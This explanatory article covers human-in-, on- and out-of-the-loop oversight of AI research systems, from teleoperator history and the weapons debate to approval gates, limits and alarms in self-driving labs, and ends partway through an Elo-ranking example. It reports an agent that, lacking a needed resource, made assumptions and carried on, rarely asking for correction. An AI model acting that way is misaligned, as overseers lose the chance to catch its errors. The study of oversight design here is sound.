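# Human-in-, on- and out-of-the-loop designs for AI decision systems in high-stakes scientific work

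## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

"Human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-out-of-the-loop" describe three ways of dividing decisions between a person and an automated system. In the first, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. In the second, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. In the third, the system decides and acts without anyone approving or overriding its individual decisions. The ideas go back to research on remote-controlled machines in the 1970s, and the terms now appear in discussions of weapons, aircraft, medicine and finance.

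Scientists have long used computers to analyse data, but AI systems now also propose hypotheses, rank them by promise, run experiments and interpret the results. The three terms matter in science because someone has to decide which of those steps should wait for human input.

A chemistry group might use an AI system to find a molecule that blocks a bacterial enzyme. The system reads the results of earlier tests, proposes some candidates, predicts how strongly each will block the enzyme, picks one, and sends the recipe to a robot that makes and tests it. Each pick amounts to a hypothesis that this compound will block the enzyme better than the others. The system then uses the new measurement in its next round of predictions. This repeated cycle of observing, proposing, deciding and acting is a decision loop. In a self-driving laboratory, robots run the experiments and an algorithm chooses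 each one based on the results so far.

### Three designs and a test

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) defines all three designs in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide for organisations in any industry. The definitions fit this example well.

With a human in the loop, the AI only supplies recommendations or input, and no decision goes ahead until a person actively approves it, such as by giving a command to proceed. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses for an unfamiliar condition and then makes the final decision. In the chemistry group, the recipe would wait in a queue until a chemist pressed "approve", a stopping point known as an approval gate.

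PDPC prefers to call the second design "human-over-the-loop", with "on-the-loop" as a synonym. The person supervises the model, can take over when it fails or encounters something unexpected, and can adjust its parameters while it runs. The robot would start on the chosen compound straight away, but a chemist watching the queue could remove the compound or forbid a solvent for the rest of the run.

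With the human out of the loop, the AI system has full control over carrying out decisions and nobody can override them. The robot would work through the night, and the chemists would find out in the morning what it had made. People may still review the system's overall performance. One of PDPC's cases is Grab, a ride-hailing company whose model makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Grab chose not to have people approve individual allocations because no one could review them at that speed and a poor match does little harm, but its staff keep reviewing how the model performs.

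A quick way to tell the designs apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the chemist goes to lunch for an hour. If the robot is still waiting when the chemist returns, the chemist is in the loop. If the robot has made the compound, the chemist is on the loop if they could have stopped it and out of the loop if they couldn't.

The test is useful partly because the labels are easy to misapply, even in PDPC's own text. PDPC's example of an over-the-loop design is a satellite navigation system that offers the driver several routes and lets the driver change the settings on the way. But the system has to wait for the driver to pick a route, so the driver is in the loop at that point. Only the later rerouting looks like supervision.

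The navigation example also shows that these terms apply to particular decisions, so a single system can contain several designs. Suade Labs, a firm whose software helps banks report to regulators, told PDPC that it keeps a human in the loop for the software's results because reading them takes expert knowledge and mistakes are expensive. It puts a human over the loop for tuning the model, which involves choosing whether to err towards false alarms or misses. Similarly, a chemist who approves a plan for 200 syntheses but has no say once it starts is in the loop for the plan and out of the loop for each compound. People who disagree about whether such a laboratory "has a human in the loop" may be talking about different decisions.

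### Where the terms come from

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Such machines, which have sensors and motors, are called teleoperators. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, while remote operators had to cope with murky water, clumsy arms and communication delays. Supervisory control could avoid some of these problems. In this arrangement, the vehicle's computer can decide and act on its own for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes the controls or reprograms it.

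Sheridan's laboratory at MIT had a manipulator with an on-the-loop design. An operator could record a routine for unscrewing a nut from a bolt and then set it running. The arm carried on unless the operator took control by pulling on the control stick or halted everything with a stop button.

"Loop" had a fairly literal meaning in this work. Signals ran from sensors to a controller and back out to motors, and the person sat on an extension of that circuit. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the whole vocabulary, a diagram by Sheridan and co-workers may be one of the earliest to show such a loop.

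Sheridan and Verplank also proposed what became known as levels of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they did so to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The widely reprinted version of the scale has ten levels, and the inaction test divides it in the middle.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
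| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Lists all the options, then a few, then one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when its program calls for it | The action has already happened |
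| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

Level 5 is an approval gate, and level 6 is supervision with a veto. The two can look almost identical on a screen, with the same compound, predicted strength and pair of buttons, except that level 6 adds a countdown. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to classify, because whether a chemist is on the loop depends on how much of the action is still to come. A chemist who hears about a synthesis only after it is finished can't stop it, but may be able to stop the next one.

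Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the original report never meant it to. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a more practical scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each.

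This suits laboratories much better than a single scale. The chemistry group might fully automate the gathering of test results, automate most of the analysis, keep the choice of compound behind an approval gate, and leave the synthesis to the robot. "Level 5" would describe one of those four tasks and mislead about the rest. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination work. For example, chemists who stop choosing compounds now have a queue to watch.

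### The argument over weapons

By 2012 the three phrases were regularly used to describe robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and fire only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input. The US Air Force had already predicted a shift from in the loop to on the loop, with people monitoring certain decisions as they were carried out.

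Human Rights Watch did much to spread the three categories, but it didn't trust the boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop". It wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it defined to include both out-of-the-loop weapons and any on-the-loop weapon with supervision so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

The C-RAM is an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A US Army publication described an operator who certifies each target, which would be an approval gate. Peter W. Singer, a specialist on robotic warfare, wrote that the operator really has only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. (The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias.) If the operator does nothing, the gun holds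 its fire under the first account and shoots under the second. The manufacturer of the Mantis, a German system, said that the operator "only has to monitor", and Human Rights Watch couldn't establish whether that included the power to override the system or meant only watching it.

Governments define these categories slightly differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that under the US military's directive on autonomy, the categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A "fire and forget" missile therefore counts as in-the-loop because a person picked the target, even though the missile does everything after that. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" includes both weapons with a human supervisor (on the loop) and weapons without one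 (out of the loop).

The lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher soon joined the debate with *Out of the Loop*, which called the 2012 report "a scathing critique" and examined whether removing people from the loop is lawful. The disagreement over terms continues. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In November 2026 the 128 states in the UN's conventional weapons treaty agreed to work on an international instrument over the next two years. Some countries objected to the verb "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express (2026), in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*.

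### Two other loops

Two other uses of the phrase cause particular confusion in science. Machine-learning researchers often say "human in the loop" when people label data or correct a model's answers so that it learns. The chemistry group might ask its members to mark a thousand old compounds as promising or hopeless and train the model on their answers. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a loop, since the corrections change what the model does, but point out that nobody designed it for oversight. Once training ends, the people who did the labelling have no say in which compound the robot makes next.

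In drug discovery and related fields, "lab in the loop" means that experimental results are fed back into the algorithm to improve its next predictions. The phrase doesn't specify what role people play, so a lab-in-the-loop system can have an approval gate before every synthesis, a supervisor with a stop button, or neither. The experiments provide some check, because the data will show when a compound fails to block its target enzyme. But this check comes after the compound has been made, which is too late if making it is dangerous.

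### What makes scientific work high-stakes

Most wrong decisions in a laboratory do little harm. A failed synthesis uses up an afternoon and some solvent, and the failure may even be informative. The choice of design matters when a wrong decision would have much more serious consequences.

PDPC gives most weight to the probability and severity of harm, and also considers the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible, and whether those affected can obtain redress. Harm to people is directly relevant to science, because the robot might make something toxic or explosive, or a compound from the queue might eventually reach volunteers in a clinical trial. Irreversibility also matters and can make a modest risk serious, since nobody can withdraw a dose that a volunteer has swallowed or recall a modified microbe from a field.

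PDPC wrote mainly for companies that make decisions about customers. Laboratories also need to consider two other kinds of loss, one of which is the waste of scarce resources. A tumour sample may hold only enough tissue for three tests, and a group may get only two days a year on a large X-ray source. If an algorithm uses either on a poor idea, no one is hurt, but a better experiment may never take place.

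The other is a false finding that people believe. If the chemistry group reports that a compound blocks the enzyme when an impurity in the sample actually blocked it, other groups may spend years on variants of the compound. This kind of harm is easy to miss because no single step looks dangerous. PDPC makes a related point about finance, where some risks appear only at the level of the group. For example, when many investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm, the whole market becomes more volatile. Many laboratories following the same flawed ranking would create a similar risk.

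Pausing for human approval can also be unsafe in high-stakes work. Some reactions need cooling or quenching on time, and cell cultures die if nobody feeds them, so an approval gate in the middle of such a process can ruin the experiment or cause more serious harm. For safety-critical systems, PDPC recommends that a person be able to take control, and that the system shut down safely where human control isn't possible. A careful design therefore specifies what state the equipment goes into while it waits for an answer.

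### The "humanwashing" objection

Wilson and colleagues think that applying the term "human in the loop" to AI decision systems mostly does harm. They argue that the phrase implies safety, while a typical definition (human input in the process "at some level") is too vague to mean much in practice.

Wilson and colleagues trace the trouble to a confusion between two kinds of loop. When a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", that person receives information and usually doesn't have to act on it. In a control loop, something acts by default, and its effects come back as new signals. Calling a person "in the loop" can therefore suggest that they have control when they only receive information. Wilson and colleagues add that decision systems aren't really loops, because information arrives from many places and the outcome doesn't routinely return to them. They call the use of this comforting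 label "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because sellers and commentators present a system in the best possible light and leave out awkward facts about what its human overseer does.

The claim about the missing return path is the weakest part of this argument, at least for science. It fits reasonably well for a system that scores loan applications, but not for the chemistry group, where the robot makes the compound, measures it, and sends the measurement back to the algorithm that chose the compound. Self-driving laboratories have a loop much like the one in Sheridan's underwater machines, and a person can have a definite place in it.

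The complaint about vagueness is much stronger, and the inaction test answers part of it. A chemist who receives an email about every compound the robot has made is "in the loop" in the colleague's sense but has no control over what it makes. Asking what happens if the chemist ignores the email reveals this lack of control. A buyer can also run the test without relying on the brochure, by leaving the console alone for an hour and seeing whether the robot starts. Wilson and colleagues list a version of the test, "Does the machine act unless halted?", among the questions a designer should consider.

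They treat this default as only one of many dimensions, though, and they are right. They also want designers to establish who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. Two laboratories can give the same answer to the inaction test and differ on all four.

PDPC's in-the-loop design requires the AI to give the person enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors behind a recommendation and how much each one counted. A chemist who sees only a molecular structure, a score of 0.91 and an "approve" button is in the loop by the inaction test, but has almost no grounds for rejecting the recommendation.

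Time pressure can limit human judgment in either design. Israel's Iron Dome, a missile defence system, recommends a response to each incoming threat, and the operator must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire, according to Human Rights Watch. This operator is in the loop, but probably exercises little more judgment than Singer's C-RAM operator, who is on the loop with a half-second veto. A chemist with forty approvals to clear before the robot's morning run has a milder version of the same problem.

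Whether a reviewer is competent depends on the person and the risk they are asked to judge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US weapons directive requires training on what a system's autonomy can and can't do, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. A synthetic chemist may be an excellent judge of whether the robot can make a compound but a poor judge of whether the compound will damage the liver. If the approval step exists to prevent liver damage, that chemist is the wrong person to give approval.

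Authority, the last of the four, is the hardest to see from outside. A technician may have a stop button, know how to use it, and have good reason to press it, but leave it alone because the last person who stopped a run had to explain the lost robot time to the head of the laboratory. The software would record that the technician supervised the run and did not object.

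## Where do people sit in today's AI research systems?

A research project contains hundreds of decisions, and a laboratory can give people a different role in each one. Suppose the chemistry group uses an AI system in its enzyme project, from picking the enzyme to publishing the result. The three designs would look like this at each stage.

| Stage | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
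| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the question | A chemist picks the enzyme | The system picks one and starts unless a chemist objects | The system picks its own targets |
| Generating hypotheses | A compound joins the list once a chemist accepts it | Compounds join automatically, and a chemist can strike them out | The system fills the list alone |
| Ranking them | A chemist signs off the order before it takes effect | The order takes effect at once, and a chemist can change it | The top score always goes first |
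| Designing the experiment | Each recipe waits for approval | Each recipe goes to the robot after a pause for a veto | Recipes go straight to the robot |
| Running it | The robot waits for a start command | The robot starts while a chemist watches with a stop button | The robot runs and nobody can step in |
| Analysing the data | A reading counts once a chemist accepts it | Readings feed the next round, and a chemist can correct them | Readings feed the next round unseen |
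| Making the claim | Nothing leaves the laboratory without approval | The system publishes on a set date unless a chemist withdraws the paper | The system publishes by itself |

Projects rarely use only one of these designs. Many let the AI generate hypotheses freely, which makes sense because an untested idea on a list does no harm. Ranking needs more care because it can take people out of decisions without their noticing. If the system scores 5,000 compounds and shows a chemist the best ten, the chemist is out of the loop for the other 4,990.

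The A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixed several human-oversight designs in one campaign. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes 53 days of work in late 2025 on lithium compounds for solid-state batteries. People chose the family of compounds and designed the first 77 samples. AI agents (language models that use tools and take actions) then proposed 263 of the remaining 275, and the robots made them without anyone approving each recipe. Software read the measurements and passed them back to the agents, but it flagged electrical readings that fitted its model badly so a person could inspect them.

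People also handled samples throughout the campaign, sealing the powders under plastic film and loading them into the X-ray machine. For the choice of compound, they were at most on the loop, since the laboratory's software has a cancel button, even though their manual work could make them appear to be in it.

A laboratory can also change people's role without changing its equipment. In *Towards an AI Fluid Scientist*, Feng, Ye and Fan (2025) ran one water tunnel in two modes to study how the wake of one cylinder shakes another behind it. In the supervised mode, researchers chose among a language model's hypotheses and plans and judged each round's results. In the automatic mode, a person picked one of five hypotheses, and the software then planned, ran and analysed experiments until another AI agent judged the evidence sufficient.

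Supervision didn't guarantee a sound plan. The first 20 or so supervised experiments on moving the front cylinder included no baseline runs with it held still, so nobody could measure the movement's effect. Feng and colleagues report that the model added the baselines when it designed the next round.

### Approval gates

At an approval gate, a person sees what the system presents and can still change everything that comes afterwards, so the gate's position matters a great deal. In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a system for empirical economics with one gate near the start and another at the end.

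HLER's agents first check which variables a dataset contains and how complete they are. They use this to propose research questions and screen out those the data can't answer. The system stops until a researcher picks a question or asks for a new batch. It then gathers the data, chooses and runs a statistical analysis, writes a paper, and revises it in response to an automated reviewer. It stops again so the researcher can decide whether the result is credible and interesting enough to finalise.

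Zhu and Wang ran HLER 14 times on three datasets, and 12 runs produced a reviewed manuscript with no human input beyond the two gates. The other two halted when a statistical model failed to converge, and the researcher could then adjust the sample and start again. Each run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost about a dollar.

At HLER's opening gate, the researcher can spend most of their effort deciding which question is worth asking, because most of the proposed questions are feasible. Two researchers judged 87% of them feasible, compared with 41% when the same language model saw only a dataset's name and a broad description of the field.

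The final gate is much harder. In one HLER run on a Chinese health survey, the researcher chose the top-ranked of eight questions, about whether education narrows the occupational gender gap among rural women, and next had to approve a 7,282-word manuscript. By then the software had chosen 19,466 observations and a method that compares each person with themselves at other dates. This method can estimate the effect of schooling only from people whose schooling changed during the survey, and most adults' schooling doesn't change. A labour economist might have objected to the method immediately, but HLER has no gate at that point.

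HLER's automated reviewer did flag doubts about whether the analysis could establish cause and effect, and its score for the paper rose from 4.6 to 6.5 out of 10 over three revisions. But the score gives the researcher little independent help because, as Zhu and Wang acknowledge, the same underlying model writes and reviews the papers.

Zhu and Wang also warn about selective reporting. At a dollar a run, a researcher could test dozens of questions and publish only the one with a statistically significant result. HLER logs the questions and analyses a researcher leaves out, which would help an auditor detect the omissions, but neither gate prevents them.

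Other systems have more checkpoints. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes BLAZE, which has checkpoints for the topic, idea, experiment, submission, and ethics and authorship. BLAZE records who made each decision, when and why, and which version of the work they approved. This record would settle many later disputes about what a reviewer saw.

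*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) lets researchers choose the number of gates, from none in "Full-Auto" mode to one at every stage in "Step-by-Step". Its SmartPause feature also stops the system when its estimated uncertainty is high. SmartPause learns to pause more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrules the system and less often where they nearly always approve. This saves time if the approvals reflect good work, but if the researcher has been approving without reading, SmartPause will pause less often at stages that nobody has checked, and the approval record will make this look justified.

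### Limits fixed in advance

Approval gates become impractical when a system takes hundreds of small actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions. A person can instead approve the boundaries once and let the system act freely within them.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent in Toronto on a plate of 28 tiny wells, most of which held different recipes for making a dye. The agent chose which well to measure next, requested the measurement, and interpreted the result. Before it could begin, a researcher had to approve the goal, the method, the permitted wells, and the size and number of injections into the instrument, and switch on the agent's permission to act. Software checked every request against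 these limits, and the agent had no direct access to the instrument.

The researcher could follow the conversation, the results and the instrument's status in a shared online room, and could withdraw permission or stop the agent at any time. The agent once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. Over the campaign, the software refused or deferred 12 requests. One came before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission, so the agent posted the request in the room instead. Most of the others were mundane, such as a request to submit a well that was already in the queue. Nobody used the stop controls, so the campaign did not test how well they work.

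The limits could still be changed after approval. About 20 minutes after approving a budget of 20 injections, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the budget to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record, skipping the approval step. This change was harmless, but a harmful one could also have skipped approval.

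A limit can also affect how a system behaves before reaching it. Liu and colleagues later replayed the saved measurements under different budgets. When the budget allowed the agent to measure all 28 wells, it worked through them in order and reached the best one at the 21st injection. With tighter budgets, it typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection. They ran the largest budget only once, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that people should choose a budget to suit the experiment's aim.

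Limits also miss any danger that nobody wrote down. The Toronto checks tested whether a request was permitted and the instrument was free, but didn't assess whether the chemistry was hazardous. The A-Lab's battery campaign screened every AI-designed recipe against human-written safety rules. It also used a formula to set the furnace temperature for two of its three agents instead of letting them choose it.

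Other projects build the restrictions into the equipment's software. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lets agents use only commands that engineers have reviewed, with settings inside an allowed range. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into automatic blocks. One such block would stop a robot from mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in household bleach, because the mixture releases chlorine gas.

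### Alarms with a safe stop

According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab's robots mix, bake and X-ray powders past midnight with nobody in the room. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work halts and a sleeping graduate student gets an alert by email and Slack. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

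While everything runs normally, the robots carry on whether or not the student wakes up, so the student is at most on the loop. Once the fault halts the work, it doesn't resume until someone acts, so the student is in the loop for the decision to restart.

*AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs the laboratory. Its dashboard shows every sample, device and task. When there is a problem, an alert shows what it is and lists possible responses, and work continues according to the operator's choice. Operators can also cancel an experiment or take a device out of service. If they cancel a running task, the task's program controls how it winds down so that no robot is interrupted abruptly.

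How well these options work depends on how well the programmers anticipated errors. By 2024 the A-Lab had made over 3,500 samples, and errors had affected about 4% of its powder-recovery tasks and 5% of its box-furnace tasks. The laboratory could rescue the task in 76% of the powder errors but only 15% of the furnace errors. The powder program had 15 error-handling routines, and the furnace program had two. Fei and colleagues also blame worn hardware and communication faults that earlier tests hadn't revealed.

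Alarms for mechanical faults do little to catch scientific mistakes, such as a misread X-ray pattern, and would not have caught the problems behind the A-Lab's disputed 2023 claims of new materials. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes broader triggers, including poor measurement quality and shrinking safety margins, which would block an action or start a safe shutdown. The scheme has yet to be validated on real equipment.

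Scientific American reports that people at the A-Lab set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next, but it also describes an AI agent that proposes the next round of experiments. Both can be true if people choose the family of materials and the agent chooses samples within it, as happened in the battery campaign.

### Steering during a run

Steering lets a scientist redirect a system while it works, without waiting for a gate or an alarm, but few systems offer much of it. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 representative AI research systems by their main channel for human feedback.

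| Feedback channel | When scientists can step in | Systems | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artifact | After the system has produced its final output | 7 | AI Scientist-v2, Kosmos |
| Discovery phase | Between phases, such as forming hypotheses and running experiments | 4 | Co-Scientist, Denario |
| Research plan | Mostly before the system carries out its plan | 4 | Organa, El Agente Q |
| Asynchronous steering and interruption | At any point during the run | 4 | FreePhDLabor, EvoScientist |

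The scientist sees and controls very different things in each row. An AI Scientist-v2 user sets the topic and judges the finished paper. A Denario user can open and edit the files that pass between phases before the system resumes. A FreePhDLabor user can interrupt at any time to correct the agents, and the correction goes into their lasting memory so that it affects later work.

A single autonomy score does not capture these differences. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey with a five-level scale, puts both Co-Scientist and AI Scientist-v2 at the level where AI executes and humans verify. But scientists can steer Co-Scientist between rounds of hypotheses, long before there is a finished product to verify.

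Steering needs either a person who keeps watching or an agent that asks for help at the right times. In a preliminary experiment on asking for help, Emami and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, ten tasks that each went from an idea to a research report. The agent scored 0.39 when it had no way to ask a person questions. When they gave it a tool for asking and encouraged its use, it asked one question across all ten tasks and scored 0.36. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24.

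Every question the agent asked received an automatic message telling it to continue, with no human help. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how much interruptions hurt performance when they bring no useful answer. It does not show that human help makes the agent worse, or whether a scientist's answers would have raised the score.

The result about asking questions is more informative, though it comes from only one model and ten tasks. When the agent lacked an important resource, it tended to make an assumption and carry on. Even when told to ask questions, it mostly asked for someone to assess its work, and only about 4% of its questions sought a correction. A laboratory therefore may not be able to rely on such an agent to report its own confusion.

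### Review afterwards

A reviewer who checks a run after it ends can see the whole record but can no longer change what happened. After the A-Lab's battery campaign, the researchers rechecked every X-ray pattern by hand. The software had identified the main materials correctly, but it had sometimes missed small impurities or matched several materials to a single peak. The agents had already used those readings to choose later samples. Fei and colleagues think the damage was limited because the agents also had information on how well each reading fitted the data.

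Good records make human review easier. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes files that line up each step of the code with video of the robot and the history of each sample. A reviewer can then check whether the robot did what the code specified.

People can't realistically check each project when a system produces papers faster than they can read them. FARS, an automated research system, started in February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in a little over 417 hours, or roughly one every two and a half hours. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) describe a tool they built to help people oversee the whole collection. They tested it on the first 103 papers, along with reviews from an automated service.

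Mission Control has seven views. A researcher can start with the spread of review scores and then see which criticisms occur together, which accompany low scores, and how they change over time. Other views track research themes and compare fields. The last plots each paper's novelty against its "impact" to suggest which papers deserve an expert's attention.

Some of the patterns would be hard to spot by reading one paper at a time. Weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and poor statistical checks were more common in papers with low scores. As FARS went on, complaints about missing methodological detail became rarer, while complaints about testing on too narrow a range of tasks became more common. People could use these patterns to improve the system before it writes more papers, but the experiments behind the existing papers are already finished.

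The main weakness is that the tool depends on automated judgments. Its "impact" score is only the automated review score, and its "novelty" score is higher for papers whose keywords are rare in the collection. A well-written paper on an unusual topic could rank highly on both despite a fatal error. Pal and Mueller warn that mistakes by the AI author and the AI reviewer may compound, and experts have not yet formally evaluated the tool. For now, it is better suited to finding recurring faults than to deciding which papers experts can safely ignore.

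### Le Cong's division of labour

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, thinks a fully self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. He told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that scientists should frame the objectives, set the constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI carries out the experiment. He compares this to a self-driving car in which the passengers choose the destination and the car drives.

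Much of this view is widely shared. In their review of the field, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) also expect people to remain central to framing problems, critical judgment and accountability. Cong is stricter than current practice about interpretation. He worries that an AI left to interpret everything will start to invent things, but the agents in Toronto and Berkeley already interpret measurements because they need to in order to choose the next experiment. In Toronto, three organic chemists later checked the agent's identification of the dye, which kept people involved in the final interpretation without making the instrument wait for them.

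Cong also recommends adding a rule to the AI's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This combines limits fixed in advance with an approval gate, and it covers actions that nobody thought to forbid. The chemistry group's robot could follow its written protocol all night, but it would have to wait for a chemist's approval before swapping in a different solvent.

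How well it works depends partly on how detailed the protocol is. If the protocol only says "purify the product", the AI can choose among many methods, some dangerous. If it specifies every movement, the AI will fill the chemists' queue with requests about trivial changes. The group would have to spell out the steps where a substitution could hurt someone or ruin the result, and allow some latitude elsewhere.

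The rule also needs enforcement, because an instruction alone relies on the agent to recognise that it has left the protocol and stop. Emami and colleagues' agent asked only one question when it could choose whether to ask. The Toronto software used a separate check, which refused the request when its agent tried to use the instrument without permission.

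## How do algorithms rank hypotheses?

Hypothesis ranking orders hypotheses by a score so that the laboratory tests the most promising ones first. A chemist who sees only the ten highest-scoring compounds out of 5,000 relies heavily on that score.

Two methods of ranking hypotheses are common. If a hypothesis is about a number that a laboratory can measure, such as how strongly a compound blocks an enzyme, a statistical model can predict the number and estimate how far off the prediction may be. If the hypothesis is a written argument, such as a page on how bacteria share resistance genes, there is often no such number, so a language model compares the arguments instead. Both methods produce an ordered list, but a high rank reflects a predicted measurement in the first and a language model's assessment of the argument in the second.

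### Predicting the result of an experiment

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) addresses how to find the highest value of an unknown function when every measurement is noisy and expensive. The chemistry group has this problem, with compounds as the inputs and blocking strength as the output.

Their method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested compound a bell curve of possible results. The middle of the curve, μ, is the prediction. The curve's width, measured by the standard deviation, σ, indicates how uncertain the prediction is. The curve is narrower for compounds that resemble several tested ones.

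In each round, the software describes each compound in numbers, such as its size and charge, and fits the model to the results so far. The model then gives μ and σ for each untested compound. A formula called an acquisition rule combines the two into one score, and the robot tests the compound with the highest score. The software adds the new result to the data, and the curves shift when it refits the model in the next round.

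The obvious rule is to test whatever has the highest prediction. But this tends to keep the group among close relatives of compounds that have already worked, and a better family of compounds may never get a test. Srinivas and colleagues analysed a rule that gives extra credit for uncertainty. They named it GP-UCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound":

score = μ + √β × σ

The weight √β controls how much uncertainty counts. Suppose the group sets it to 2. Its best compound so far blocks 65% of the enzyme's activity, and it has three candidates left. (The last column uses a different rule, explained below.)

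| Compound | Prediction (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | GP-UCB score | Expected improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 4 | 70 + 2 × 4 = 78 | 5.2 |
| B | 62% | 15 | 62 + 2 × 15 = 92 | 4.6 |
| C | 40% | 20 | 40 + 2 × 20 = 80 | 1.0 |

Compound B ranks first and compound A last, even though A has the best predicted result. The model gives A about a 95% chance of landing between 62% and 78%, so testing it offers a small gain at best. B could turn out much worse than A, but it could also reach 92%.

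Suppose the robot makes B and it blocks only 55%. B's uncertainty almost disappears, and its score falls to just over 55. If the other predictions stay the same, C is tested next, with a score of 80, and A is tested third. The group will have run two experiments before making the compound predicted to work best, but it will have learned about two parts of the chemistry where the model's predictions were very uncertain.

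The order depends on √β, which somebody chose. If it were below about 0.73, A would go first. A chemist who sees only the list can't tell whether the top compound ranks first because it is predicted to work or because the prediction is very uncertain. Showing μ and σ beside the score would make this clear with little extra effort.

The choice of acquisition rule can also change the ranking, even when the data and predictions are the same. Expected improvement, another popular rule, scores each compound by how much it would beat the current best on average, counting any shortfall as zero. It ranks the compounds A, B, C, while GP-UCB ranks them B, C, A.

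Srinivas and colleagues proved upper limits on GP-UCB's cumulative regret, which is the gap between the best possible result and the algorithm's result, added up over all tests. For many common versions of the model, this total grows more slowly than the number of tests, so the average gap per test shrinks towards zero.

The proof assumes that the unknown function roughly fits the model, with similar inputs giving similar outputs. This assumption can fail in chemistry, where changing one or two atoms can destroy a compound's activity. The guarantee also applies only to the quantity that the laboratory measures. If an impurity causes the blocking, the algorithm may select for impure samples.

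Robots often test many compounds at once, and software that simply picked the 50 highest-scoring compounds might fill a plate with near-copies of a single compound. *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) adapted the scoring rule to batches.

Their version relies on the fact that the width of a Gaussian process's curves depends on which compounds the group has tested, not on their results. So the software can pick B, narrow the curves of everything similar to B as if B's result were already in, and then pick the next compound. Desautels and colleagues proved that working in batches increases cumulative regret by only a constant factor, whatever the batch size. But a larger batch gives people fewer chances to step in, because neither a chemist nor a surprising result can change the choice of compounds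 until the whole plate is finished.

### Comparing hypotheses in pairs

When hypotheses are arguments in prose, developers often rank them with an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human assessor. Many systems have the judge compare two hypotheses at a time, because marks out of ten are hard to keep consistent over hundreds of hypotheses.

An Elo rating, a method borrowed from chess, turns those verdicts into a ranking. Every hypothesis starts with the same rating. Before each comparison, a formula gives a hypothesis's expected result, E, between 0 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win):

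E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) / 400))

Afterwards, the rating changes according to how far the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) differed from E:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − E)

K limits how much one comparison can change a rating. Suppose the chemistry group has four ideas for blocking its enzyme: plug the pocket where it binds its target, remove a metal atom it needs, stop its hinge from moving, or stop its two halves from joining. Suppose also that each idea starts with a rating of 1200 and K is 32.

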